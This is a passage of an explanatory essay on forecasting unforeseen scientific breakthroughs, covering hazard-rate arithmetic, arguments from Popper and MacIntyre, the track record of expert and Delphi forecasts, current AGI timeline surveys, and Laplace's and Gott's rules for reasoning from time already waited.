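# Forecasting when unforeseen scientific breakthroughs will arrive, and whether rising investment makes them likely

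## What it means to forecast an unknown discovery

Forecasting a scientific breakthrough means estimating how likely it is that someone will make a discovery by a certain date, when nobody yet has the idea behind it. A breakthrough here is a new idea or method that nobody could have fully described beforehand and that makes possible something existing methods could not do. Governments, charities and companies often make such forecasts, mostly without writing them down. Whether an agency funds fusion energy for another decade or stops, it has taken some view of fusion's chances. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that because people have to choose between research problems, they already judge implicitly when the work is worthwhile, and may judge badly.

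Most of the vocabulary comes from the study of how long people live and machines last. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, traces the methods to nineteenth-century insurance companies that needed to set profitable rates for insuring ships and lives.

### Known routes and missing ideas

Many very large goals need no new idea. Engineers planning a bigger bridge than the last one can price the steel and labour and look up what earlier bridges cost. They may well finish late and over budget, but they have data on which to base an estimate. Cotton-Barratt's example is giving a laptop to every child, which is hard but consists of repeating a known task many times. Repetition also improves the estimate. A proofreader can predict the time for a 100,000-word book more reliably than the time for one page, because the slow and quick pages average out.

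He contrasts this with building an economically efficient fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) and producing a machine superintelligence. He writes that we do not know the difficulty of such problems even to within a factor of ten. Someone only has to solve each problem once, so there is no repeated task to measure. Breaking a problem into parts is of limited help because one part can contain nearly all the difficulty, so a team that has finished nine parts out of ten may still have most of the work left.

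Projects often combine predictable work with an unknown discovery. For a fusion power station, engineers can estimate the cost of the concrete and turbines but not of the missing science, so their estimate is a minimum for the total. Some projects instead have an approximate upper limit on how long they will take, because a slow, routine method would certainly work and the only uncertainty is whether someone will find a faster one.

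The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a clear example of a goal that was known long before the idea needed to reach it. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and for 167 years mathematicians knew exactly what they wanted to prove but could not prove it. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had developed over about six weeks with Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the proof as roughly 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step mechanically. A mathematician asked in 1900 to predict the date of the proof would have had very little evidence to use, and would surely not have guessed its form.

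### What, when and whether

People who talk about forecasting discoveries tend to run together three questions: what someone will discover, when, and whether anyone ever will.

A forecaster can describe an unknown breakthrough only partly, at best. Riemann could write down the goal but not the missing idea, because a full description of the idea would have been the idea. A forecaster may still be able to estimate whether and when a breakthrough will come, just as an insurer can price a policy without knowing how the client will die. But the insurer has records of many thousands of similar clients, while a given discovery happens only once, and much of the difficulty in forecasting discoveries comes from finding a substitute for those records.

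Whether a discovery will happen is also a separate question from when. A drug's final clinical trial has a scheduled end date, but whether the drug works is still unknown. Other goals will almost certainly be reached some day, but the date could fall almost anywhere in the next century and a half. Some goals are impossible. If a conjecture is false, for example, no amount of effort will produce a proof.

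### Priors and reference classes

A forecaster starts with a prior, the probability assigned to an event before taking a given piece of evidence into account. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) illustrates this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do virtually any intellectual task a human can. He describes someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year this person is told how many researchers and how much computing the field has used, and that AGI does not exist yet. The probability that this person could reasonably give to AGI arriving by some later year is a prior, which reading the actual research would then raise or lower.

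Forecasters often choose a prior from a reference class, a set of past cases they judge similar enough to the present one to supply a starting estimate. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended this "outside view" because people who consider only the details of their own project tend to underestimate its cost and duration.

Every case belongs to many reference classes. Before 2026, the Riemann hypothesis was a conjecture in number theory, a famous problem that remained unsolved after a century of attempts, and one of the countless statements that somebody has tried to prove. Typical solution times differ enormously between these classes, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one is right. Davidson faced this problem with AGI. He considered technologies that a serious research field was openly trying to build, as well as developments that transformed work and society.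 He conceded that choosing among such classes and relating them to AGI takes highly subjective judgment.

### The hazard rate, and an example at 2% a year

The hazard rate is the chance that a discovery arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. A 2% hazard rate in the fiftieth year therefore applies only to searches that are still going in that year. Statisticians write the rate as λ(t), where t is the number of years since the search began. NIST compares it to a car's speedometer, which may read 45 miles an hour now and something different a moment later.

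The cumulative hazard, written Λ(t), is the hazard rate added up over all the years of the search so far. It is not itself a probability, and it can grow past 1. To turn it into one, begin with the chance of failure. Epoch AI, a research group that has worked through Davidson's method, gets the chance of reaching a date without the discovery by multiplying together each year's chance of "not yet". At a hazard rate of 2%, ten years of failure have a probability of 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 0.82, so the chance of success within ten years is about 18%. When many factors each fall slightly short of 1, their product depends almost entirely on the sum of the shortfalls, and that sum is the cumulative hazard. In continuous time the relation is exact:

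chance of discovery by year t = 1 − e^(−Λ(t)), where e is about 2.718.

If the hazard rate stays at 2% a year for as long as the search lasts, the cumulative hazard after t years is 0.02 × t. Solving the formula for t shows that the chance reaches a level p after t = −ln(1 − p) / 0.02 years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 25%, this is 0.288 / 0.02, or 14.4 years.

| Years of search | Cumulative hazard | Chance that the discovery has arrived |
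|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 18% |
| 14.4 | 0.29 | 25% |
| 34.7 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 69.3 | 1.39 | 75% |
| 150 | 3.00 | 95% |

A 2% chance each year does not make a discovery certain within 50 years, as the row for 50 years shows. People often make the mistake of adding the yearly chances together, but each one applies only if the search has not already succeeded.

Eventual success is very likely in this example, but its date is very uncertain. The average wait is 50 years, with a one-in-four chance that the discovery comes within about 14 years and the same chance that it takes more than 69. The middle 90% of outcomes range from under 3 years to 150. These figures assume that the forecaster knows the hazard rate exactly, which nobody does for a real breakthrough. Halving the rate to 1% doubles every date in the table, so the chance of success reaches 50% after 69 years instead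 of 35.

If a discovery has a known, constant rate that gives it even odds of arriving within 35 years, and 35 years pass without success, the odds for the next 35 are still even. The rate was already known, so the failure gives no reason to revise it. When the rate is unknown, a long failure is evidence that it is low, and forecasters who reason from the time already waited rely on this.

The rate also doesn't have to stay constant. In *Survival Models*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, Germán Rodríguez describes a constant rate as the simplest possible case, and probably too simple to be useful in applications on its own. NIST reports that most manufactured products have a high failure rate at first, which then levels off and rises again as parts wear out. No comparable curve exists for discoveries. More researchers or better instruments could raise the rate, and it could fall once people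 have tried the obvious approaches. The argument that sustained funding makes success likely depends a good deal on which effect is larger.

The same notation can express whether a discovery will ever arrive. Rodríguez points out that an event is certain to happen eventually only if its cumulative hazard grows without limit. A search can therefore continue forever, with some chance of success every year, and still fail. For example, if the hazard rate starts at 2% a year and halves about every 35 years, the cumulative hazard never gets much above 1, and the probability that the discovery ever arrives stays below two-thirds.

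The chance that a goal is impossible has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that the goal is impossible, and assumes a hazard rate of 2% a year if it is possible. The overall chance of success can then never exceed 80%, and it takes 49 years instead of 35 to reach 50%. After 35 years without a result, the probability that the goal is impossible rises from 20% to about a third, because an impossible goal was certain to go unachieved for that long, while a possible one had only about an even chance of doing so. Rodríguez notes that when an event has not happened, we may be unable to tell whether it ever will. Davidson allowed for this in his AGI forecast by reserving 10% of his initial weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible, or 20% in his most cautious version.

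### Why the question matters for artificial intelligence

Today's best-known AI systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text. George Musser explained in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that doing this well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He also reported that the meaning of AGI has shifted as the term has spread. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that month that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model. Some older definitions would put the arrival several years earlier, while other researchers say that present systems still lack essential faculties. Forecasters therefore have to define AGI before they can predict when it will arrive. Davidson's definition also requires that the programs do the work at no greater cost than a human.

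LLMs are also the current paradigm in AI, the general approach that most researchers build on. Many researchers have doubted that making LLMs larger can produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 AI researchers in 2025, before the models of 2026 existed. TechSpot reported that 76% of them thought it unlikely or very unlikely that adding computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI. According to The Decoder, the accompanying panel of 24 researchers named long-term planning, continuous learning and a structured memory of past events among the things the systems lacked.

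Many people who think AGI requires at least one breakthrough conclude that it must be far off. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts the premise for the sake of argument but rejects the conclusion. It argues that a new paradigm might arrive within a few years, and that much depends on how different from LLMs it would have to be.

The essay is right on the narrow logical point that we can't infer the hazard rate just from knowing that a goal needs a new idea. At a rate of 2% a year, the idea has an 18% chance of arriving within a decade. The chance is 2% at a rate of 0.2%, and 63% at a rate of 10%. Anyone who thinks AGI is far off because it needs a new idea is also assuming that the rate is low, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

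## Whether experts can foresee new ideas

The people who work on a problem are the obvious ones to ask about its hazard rate, because they know which approaches have failed, who is trying what, and whether there has been recent progress. But according to a well-known philosophical argument, their expertise cannot help, because nobody can predict a really new idea without already having it.

### Popper, MacIntyre and the wheel

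Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) argues against the belief that history follows laws that let us foresee its course. In the preface, he reasoned that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. The argument depends mostly on the claim about scientific knowledge. Popper thought that claim convincing in itself, and the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his reason: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A physicist who could work out today what physics will discover in 2040 would be making that discovery today. Popper admitted that this short version was not a logical proof. He also made a stronger claim, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by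 scientific methods.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retells the argument as a story in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), and credits the example to Popper. In the Stone Age, one person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. Another asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then realizes that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it in the future. MacIntyre concludes that predicting an invention involves saying what it is, and that for a radically new concept this amounts to inventing it.

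MacIntyre says "radically" new because people have predicted some inventions. Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before anyone built an aeroplane. But anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two ideas, so MacIntyre counts the flying machine as new but not radically new. He also excludes lucky prophecies, because he is interested only in predictions made on good grounds.

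The argument correctly rules out predicting the content of a new idea, but it doesn't rule out predicting when one will arrive. The Stone Age forecaster could have given a one-in-five chance that within ten years somebody would find a way for one person to move a load that then took four. He could have said this without knowing how the invention would work. His friend would have understood the forecast, and they could have checked it ten years later.

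Popper's point is stronger when nobody can even state the goal. No physicist in 1850 could have asked when anyone would discover quantum entanglement, because the question makes no sense without the concept. At most, a forecaster could have made a vague prediction, such as that physics had a good chance of gaining a basic new concept within a century, and people would later have argued about whether it had come true.

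MacIntyre's second argument comes from mathematics. He imagines a computer program that uses the present state of mathematics, its history and the talents of living mathematicians to pick out some unproved formulas that will have a proof within ten years. He argues that a theorem of Alonzo Church makes such a program impossible. In the 1930s Church showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula in a system rich enough to express arithmetic, whether the formula is provable.

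The theorem doesn't support this conclusion. Church ruled out a procedure that handles every formula without error, but a forecaster doesn't need to handle every formula or always be right. Someone who gives a conjecture a 30% chance of being proved by 2036 has not decided whether it is provable. If the forecaster says "30%" about a hundred conjectures and mathematicians prove about thirty of them in time, the forecasts were good. MacIntyre himself writes that he has no strict proof that the unpredictable will stay unpredictable, only that he can't make the alternative intelligible.

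He also concedes that scholars can explain why discoveries come more often in some periods than in others, and that they have established such explanations for certain kinds of discovery, in work that goes back to Francis Galton. This matters for estimating dates, because if the frequency of discoveries has causes that people can study, someone who has no idea what the next discovery will be can still learn something about the hazard rate.

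Experts lose much of their usual advantage over outsiders when the key step is missing, because they have to rely on indirect signs such as how fast partial results are coming, how many promising approaches are left and how many people are trying them. Outsiders can see some of those signs too, and whether experts interpret them better is an empirical question.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

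Experts can also be wrong about a question that they can state completely. Theoretical computer scientists worked for more than fifty years on one such question, how few operations are needed to multiply two matrices (tables of numbers). The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly to the blocks of a large matrix, his method reduces the count to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. It cannot be below 2, because every method has to produce all n² entries of the answer.

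*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be exactly 2. They had little evidence for it. By 2024, decades of work had lowered the best method's exponent to about 2.371, and nobody could prove that the true value was above 2. In Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), Chris Umans of Caltech said that he wanted the exponent to be 2 "because it's beautiful", and that it was hard to distinguish scientific thinking from wishful thinking. But when Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who then held the record jointly with Josh Alman, had once asked Strassen whether 2 was attainable, he had answered no five times in a row.

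In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Human mathematicians soon re-proved the result in several ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained it for other specialists. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two matrices with a million rows each takes about 32 trillion operations, compared with one trillion if the exponent were 2.

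The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that over the decades he often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" in 2. He was sceptical only because he saw no strong argument for 2, though he had none for a higher value either. But he too misjudged how hard it would be to prove a lower bound above 2, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, perhaps the most famous open problem in his field.

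Popper's argument doesn't explain this mistake, because researchers in 1975 could describe both possibilities, an exponent of 2 or a larger one, and it was logically possible for them to guess right. Many of them seem to have treated a hope as evidence.

Specialists do sometimes guess answers correctly. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture implying that, for a broad class of yes-or-no problems, quantum computers have no very large advantage on most inputs. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, notes that most specialists already doubted that such an advantage existed, and the proof of November 2026 confirmed their view. Two cases are too few to show how often experts are right, but they do suggest asking confident experts why they are confident. For matrix multiplication, Umans had given a candid answer to that question five years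 before the proof.

### Rutherford, Szilard and Wilbur Wright

People who distrust experts' predictions of when breakthroughs will arrive usually cite a few famous mistakes. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading figure in nuclear physics, told a meeting of the British Association that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, was annoyed when he read about the speech in *The Times*. He later said he was crossing a street when he realized that a reaction could sustain itself if an element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one. In the popular version of the story, he had the idea within a day of the speech.

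The popular version of Szilard's story is incomplete. It rests largely on his own recollections, written many years later, and the exact day is uncertain. He applied for a patent in the spring of 1934, so the idea does date from about then. But he knew of no element that behaved as he needed, and one of his first candidates, beryllium, doesn't work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for uranium fission only in December 1938, and the first reactor ran four years later.

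Rutherford's remark was also narrower than the legend suggests. He was talking about firing particles at atoms in an accelerator, and he was right that this uses far more energy than it releases, because nearly all the particles miss. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford was less dismissive in private and advised a senior British official, Maurice Hankey, to keep an eye on the subject. His public statement was wrong because it left no room for a method not yet known. Experts are probably prone to this error because their expertise is in the known methods.

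Wilbur Wright told an audience in Paris in 1908 that he had said to his brother Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. The brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903. A biography that Orville authorised gives Wilbur's figure as a thousand years, so the wording is doubtful. The reason for his pessimism is better documented. The glider they tested in the summer of 1901 produced much less lift than the published tables had led them to expect. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, measured the lift of small model wings, and used the results to design a much better glider.

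Even if every detail were accurate, such stories would be very weak evidence about experts in general, because people remember the predictions that turned out wrong. Suppose a thousand experts each say a different invention is fifty years away, and all are right about the average wait, so the hazard rate is 2% a year. About 39 of the inventions will arrive within two years. A collection of only those 39 predictions would be misleading because it would omit the other 961.

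It is also easy to find experts who were too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Because examples can be picked to support either view, measuring how good experts are requires taking a whole set of forecasts made before the results came in and counting how many were right.

### How well dated forecasts have done

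Forecasters who give probabilities are easy to score. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events they rate at 20% happen about 20% of the time. The usual measure for a single forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

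Most long-range forecasts of technology are harder to score, because the forecasters gave a single date or no probability. An early large set came from a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published in 1964. It had about eighty participants on six panels, whose subjects included scientific breakthroughs, automation and space. The study used the Delphi method, which Helmer and others at RAND had devised so that a group could pool its judgement without its most senior or talkative members dominating.

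The panellists filled in questionnaires anonymously, without meeting. They first listed developments they thought possible in the next fifty years, then estimated dates for them. Gordon and Helmer reported back the median date and the range covering the middle half of the answers, and asked people with unusual answers to give their reasons. The panellists could revise their dates in the next round, and there were four rounds in all.

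| Development | Panel's median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic translation between languages | early 1970s | Rough but widely used in the 2000s, good in the late 2010s |
| Lasers working at X-ray wavelengths | mid-1980s | Physicists at Livermore demonstrated one in 1984 |
| A machine that understands printed IQ tests and scores above 150 | about 1990 | 2020s |
| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | mid-1990s | Nobody has achieved it |
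| Correcting some hereditary defects by altering genes | about 2000 | French doctors reported the first clear success in 2000 |

The panel's forecasts of the X-ray laser and the gene treatment, made 20 and 36 years ahead, were remarkably good. Both inventions needed ideas that nobody had in 1964, so the panel's success also counts against the strongest reading of Popper's argument. The panel expected the machines decades too early, and nobody can yet make the universal vaccine it forecast. Five items with fairly clear outcomes are too few to establish a success rate, and many of the others are hard to score. For example, the panel expected physicists to reform their theories by about 1980, simplifying particle theory and clearing up the confusion between quantum mechanics and relativity. Physicists did greatly simplify particle theory during the 1970s, but they did not reconcile quantum mechanics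 with general relativity, so the forecast was at best half right.

Delphi panels also tend to agree more with each round, since people whose answers are far from the median often move towards it. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. If none of the panelists has the missing idea, they may converge on a date only because they have seen what the others guessed.

Reviews of other collections have found similarly mixed results. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For a 2002 article, Richard Albright had a small panel score the list. The panel rated about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications as correct, and fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributed this to computing's long, steady trends in cost and performance, which forecasters could extend. In 2013 Shannon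 Fye and colleagues examined several hundred technology forecasts. They found that quantitative methods such as extending trends did better than qualitative methods such as expert opinion, and that accuracy fell as the time horizon grew.

The researcher Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this literature in 2019 and concluded that we don't know how well people can forecast decades ahead, not that they can't. Past forecasters had seldom stated what would count as success or how probable they thought it was. Nobody knows how hard the questions were either, and a forecaster with no skill can get 90% of easy predictions right.

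In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed an often-cited collection of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the field's early years. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whenever it was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but this comparison contained a serious mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, later pointed out that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column about how people arrived at their predictions instead, by accident, and they agreed that this was an error.

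The finding about 15 to 25 years does not depend on that column. It gives reason to doubt the forecasts, because a predicted date that stays about twenty years away as the decades pass can hardly reflect progress. But such forecasts were not necessarily all foolish, since a forecaster who assumed a constant hazard rate would also give the same waiting time every year.

In a more recent test, a four-month tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, 169 participants gave probabilities on questions about catastrophic risks. Rose Hadshar describes them as a mixture of subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants had incentives to be accurate and to write persuasive reasons. One question was whether AI systems would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school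 students. They did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

These forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, both very poor. A calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to each of forty-odd events should expect one of them to happen, so a single miss doesn't prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. The outcome does favour the experts a little, since they gave it nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But this is only one question, and the institute singled it out because the result was surprising, so it has the same weakness as the Rutherford story.

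### Present forecasts for AGI

Nobody can yet score forecasts of artificial general intelligence to everyone's satisfaction, so the best available check is whether the forecasts are consistent with each other and over time.

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers, polling people who publish at leading AI conferences. It mainly asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast gave this an even chance of happening by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered.

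The predicted date thus barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The 2022 survey closed a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the researchers had a good reason to revise their answers. Still, a forecaster who expects to raise an event's probability next year ought to raise it now. A jump of this size means either that the year's news was very surprising or that many of the earlier answers had little basis.

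In the same survey, AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast was 2116. This is inconsistent with the forecast for every task, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The change of wording moved the date by 69 years, far more than the dates moved between survey rounds.

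A group's average forecast can also change merely because different people are answering, so *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows individuals with good track records. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, moved his expected date later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The project models the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the project's dates only slightly earlier, although the project had substantially reworked its model.

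The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given in April and May by the institute's standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute asked whether more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and if so when. Its strict definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as the human.

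The widely quoted median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Someone who held all of these median views would put the overall chance of AGI at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with 50% reached only in the later 2050s.

Forecasters on this question are also predicting other forecasters' opinions, which may not match the facts. Critics objected to how the institute presented the results of an earlier question that also depended on the panel's later judgement. The institute then revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

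The panel's shorter-term forecasts give some indication of how well it is keeping up with AI progress. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. When the survey opened, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the expected increase had occurred with more than seven months of the year left. By then, the experts who had also answered the institute's first survey in 2025 had raised their estimate of AI's overall impact by 2040, and the superforecasters had raised theirs by nearly twice as much.

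Leaders of AI companies expect AGI much sooner. The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected it within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". His co-founder Shane Legg has given dates close to 2028 for many years. Digg reported his latest estimate in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

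| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
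| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI": AI can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | 65% before 2028 |

The forecasts disagree partly because they use different milestones. Legg's is a system that can do what an ordinary person can, while the institute's panel had to imagine one better than nearly every professional in every office job. Hassabis's is harder in another way, because a system would have to be capable of breakthroughs itself to meet it. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

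Different definitions don't easily explain why Hassabis's forecast is two decades earlier than the panel's, though, since his milestone looks at least as demanding as theirs. He and Legg see unreleased systems that most of the panel do not. They also run a company that benefits when investors and recruits believe AGI is near. Outsiders have no good way to separate the influence of this access from that of the business interest. Experts also disagree about how many new ideas AI still needs.

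The forecasts differ even more when converted to hazard rates. A 20% chance by 2039 is a little under 2% a year. Legg's 65% chance for his easier milestone covers only about thirteen months, which is roughly 60% a year.

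## Estimates from the time already waited

Because experts disagree so widely, some forecasters rely only on how long people have been trying and how often they have succeeded. These facts are easier to agree on, but turning them into a probability requires an assumption about how likely success was before anyone tried, and forecasters disagree about that too.

### Laplace's rule

In the early nineteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a try with the same unknown chance of success. A forecaster can treat each year of research the same way, with an unknown chance p that the year's work succeeds. Laplace's rule assumes that, before the first try, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

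For a known p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1), and the average for n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that n failures will be followed by another, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). What remains is the chance of success:

chance of success on the next try, after n failures = 1 / (n + 2).

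If s of the n tries succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the estimate is never 0 or 1.

Davidson applied the rule to AGI, mainly to show what was wrong with it. He counted 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020, which makes the chance of success in the next year 1/66, or 1.5%. The chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%. If AGI has still not arrived at the end of 2026, the figure falls to 10/81, or 12%, because only ten years remain.

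The rule's worst fault is its high starting estimate. With no failures yet, the formula gives 1/2. Someone who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious projects hardly ever succeed that fast, and people knew this in 1956. Davidson points out that the 64 failures don't fully correct the mistake, since a more sensible starting chance would also lower the figure for 2036. He instead takes the starting chance from similar past cases.

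The answer also depends on the length of a "try", which is arbitrary. With tries of two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83%, and with tries of one month it is 99%.

This second fault matters much less after a long wait. The estimated chance of arrival between 2020 and 2036 is 19.5% if each try lasts two years and 20.0% if each lasts a month. The starting date matters far more. If the count begins with the industrial revolution in 1800, the chance by 2036 is 7%. If it begins in 2000, around the time that computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable, the chance is 43%.

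### Gott's rule

As the tries get shorter, Laplace's rule approaches a simpler formula. After a wait of T years,

chance of an arrival within t more years = t / (T + t).

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula differently in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He assumed that we observe a thing at a random moment in its existence. There is then an even chance that it will last at least as long again as it already has. He had tried this in 1969 on the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old. There was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life, and so a 50% chance that it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. To forecast a discovery, one applies the same reasoning to the wait for it.

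Gott's usual forecast is a 95% range, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. His *Space Longevity* reports a test on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. The range was right for 94.55% of them, with one case still undecided.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that such a rule gets the right overall score whatever the true pattern of lifespans, even for humans, where it is a bad guide. For example, it gives an 80-year-old an even chance of reaching 160. But if we guess every year that each person has as many years left as they have already lived, we will be too low throughout the first half of each life and too high throughout the second, so the errors balance exactly.

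*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) describes a bet that Caves, a physicist, offered Gott on the same point. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott replied that he didn't bet, and that his rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs had died.

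According to Caves, Gott's argument works only while we don't know the age. Once we learn that a dog is 14, we can estimate its remaining life from how long 14-year-old dogs live, and having seen it at a random moment adds no further information. He accepts the formula for things with no known time scale, but thinks such things are rare. When Gott made a forecast for the Chicago White Sox in 1996, they had not won the World Series since 1917. His rule implied a 10% chance that they would win by 2005, the year they did win. Assuming that all the major-league clubs had equal chances each year would have given 26%.

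### Lindy's law and the unknown rate

Lindy's law is the same formula expressed as a rule of thumb. It says that a wait that has lasted T years has an even chance of lasting at least T more. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after a story about comedians at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. Ord notes that Mandelbrot wrote about the average remaining time, whereas t/(T + t) makes T the median remaining time, and the two versions are incompatible. In the median version, the average remaining time is infinite because extremely long waits are too likely.

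Ord also gives a better reason than Gott's for using the law. Suppose a discovery has a constant hazard rate, but the forecaster doesn't know it and considers every rate from zero up to some maximum equally likely. Each year of failure is evidence against the higher rates. After a long wait of T years, the forecaster's estimate of the rate is about 1/T, or 10% a year after ten years and 2% after fifty. The estimate falls because the wait shows that the problem was probably hard all along, not because the problem has become harder.

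This works only if the true rate could be extremely close to zero. A forecaster who is sure the rate is at least 1% a year will never lower the estimate below 1%, however long the wait, and Lindy's law will gradually stop applying.

### When there have been several events

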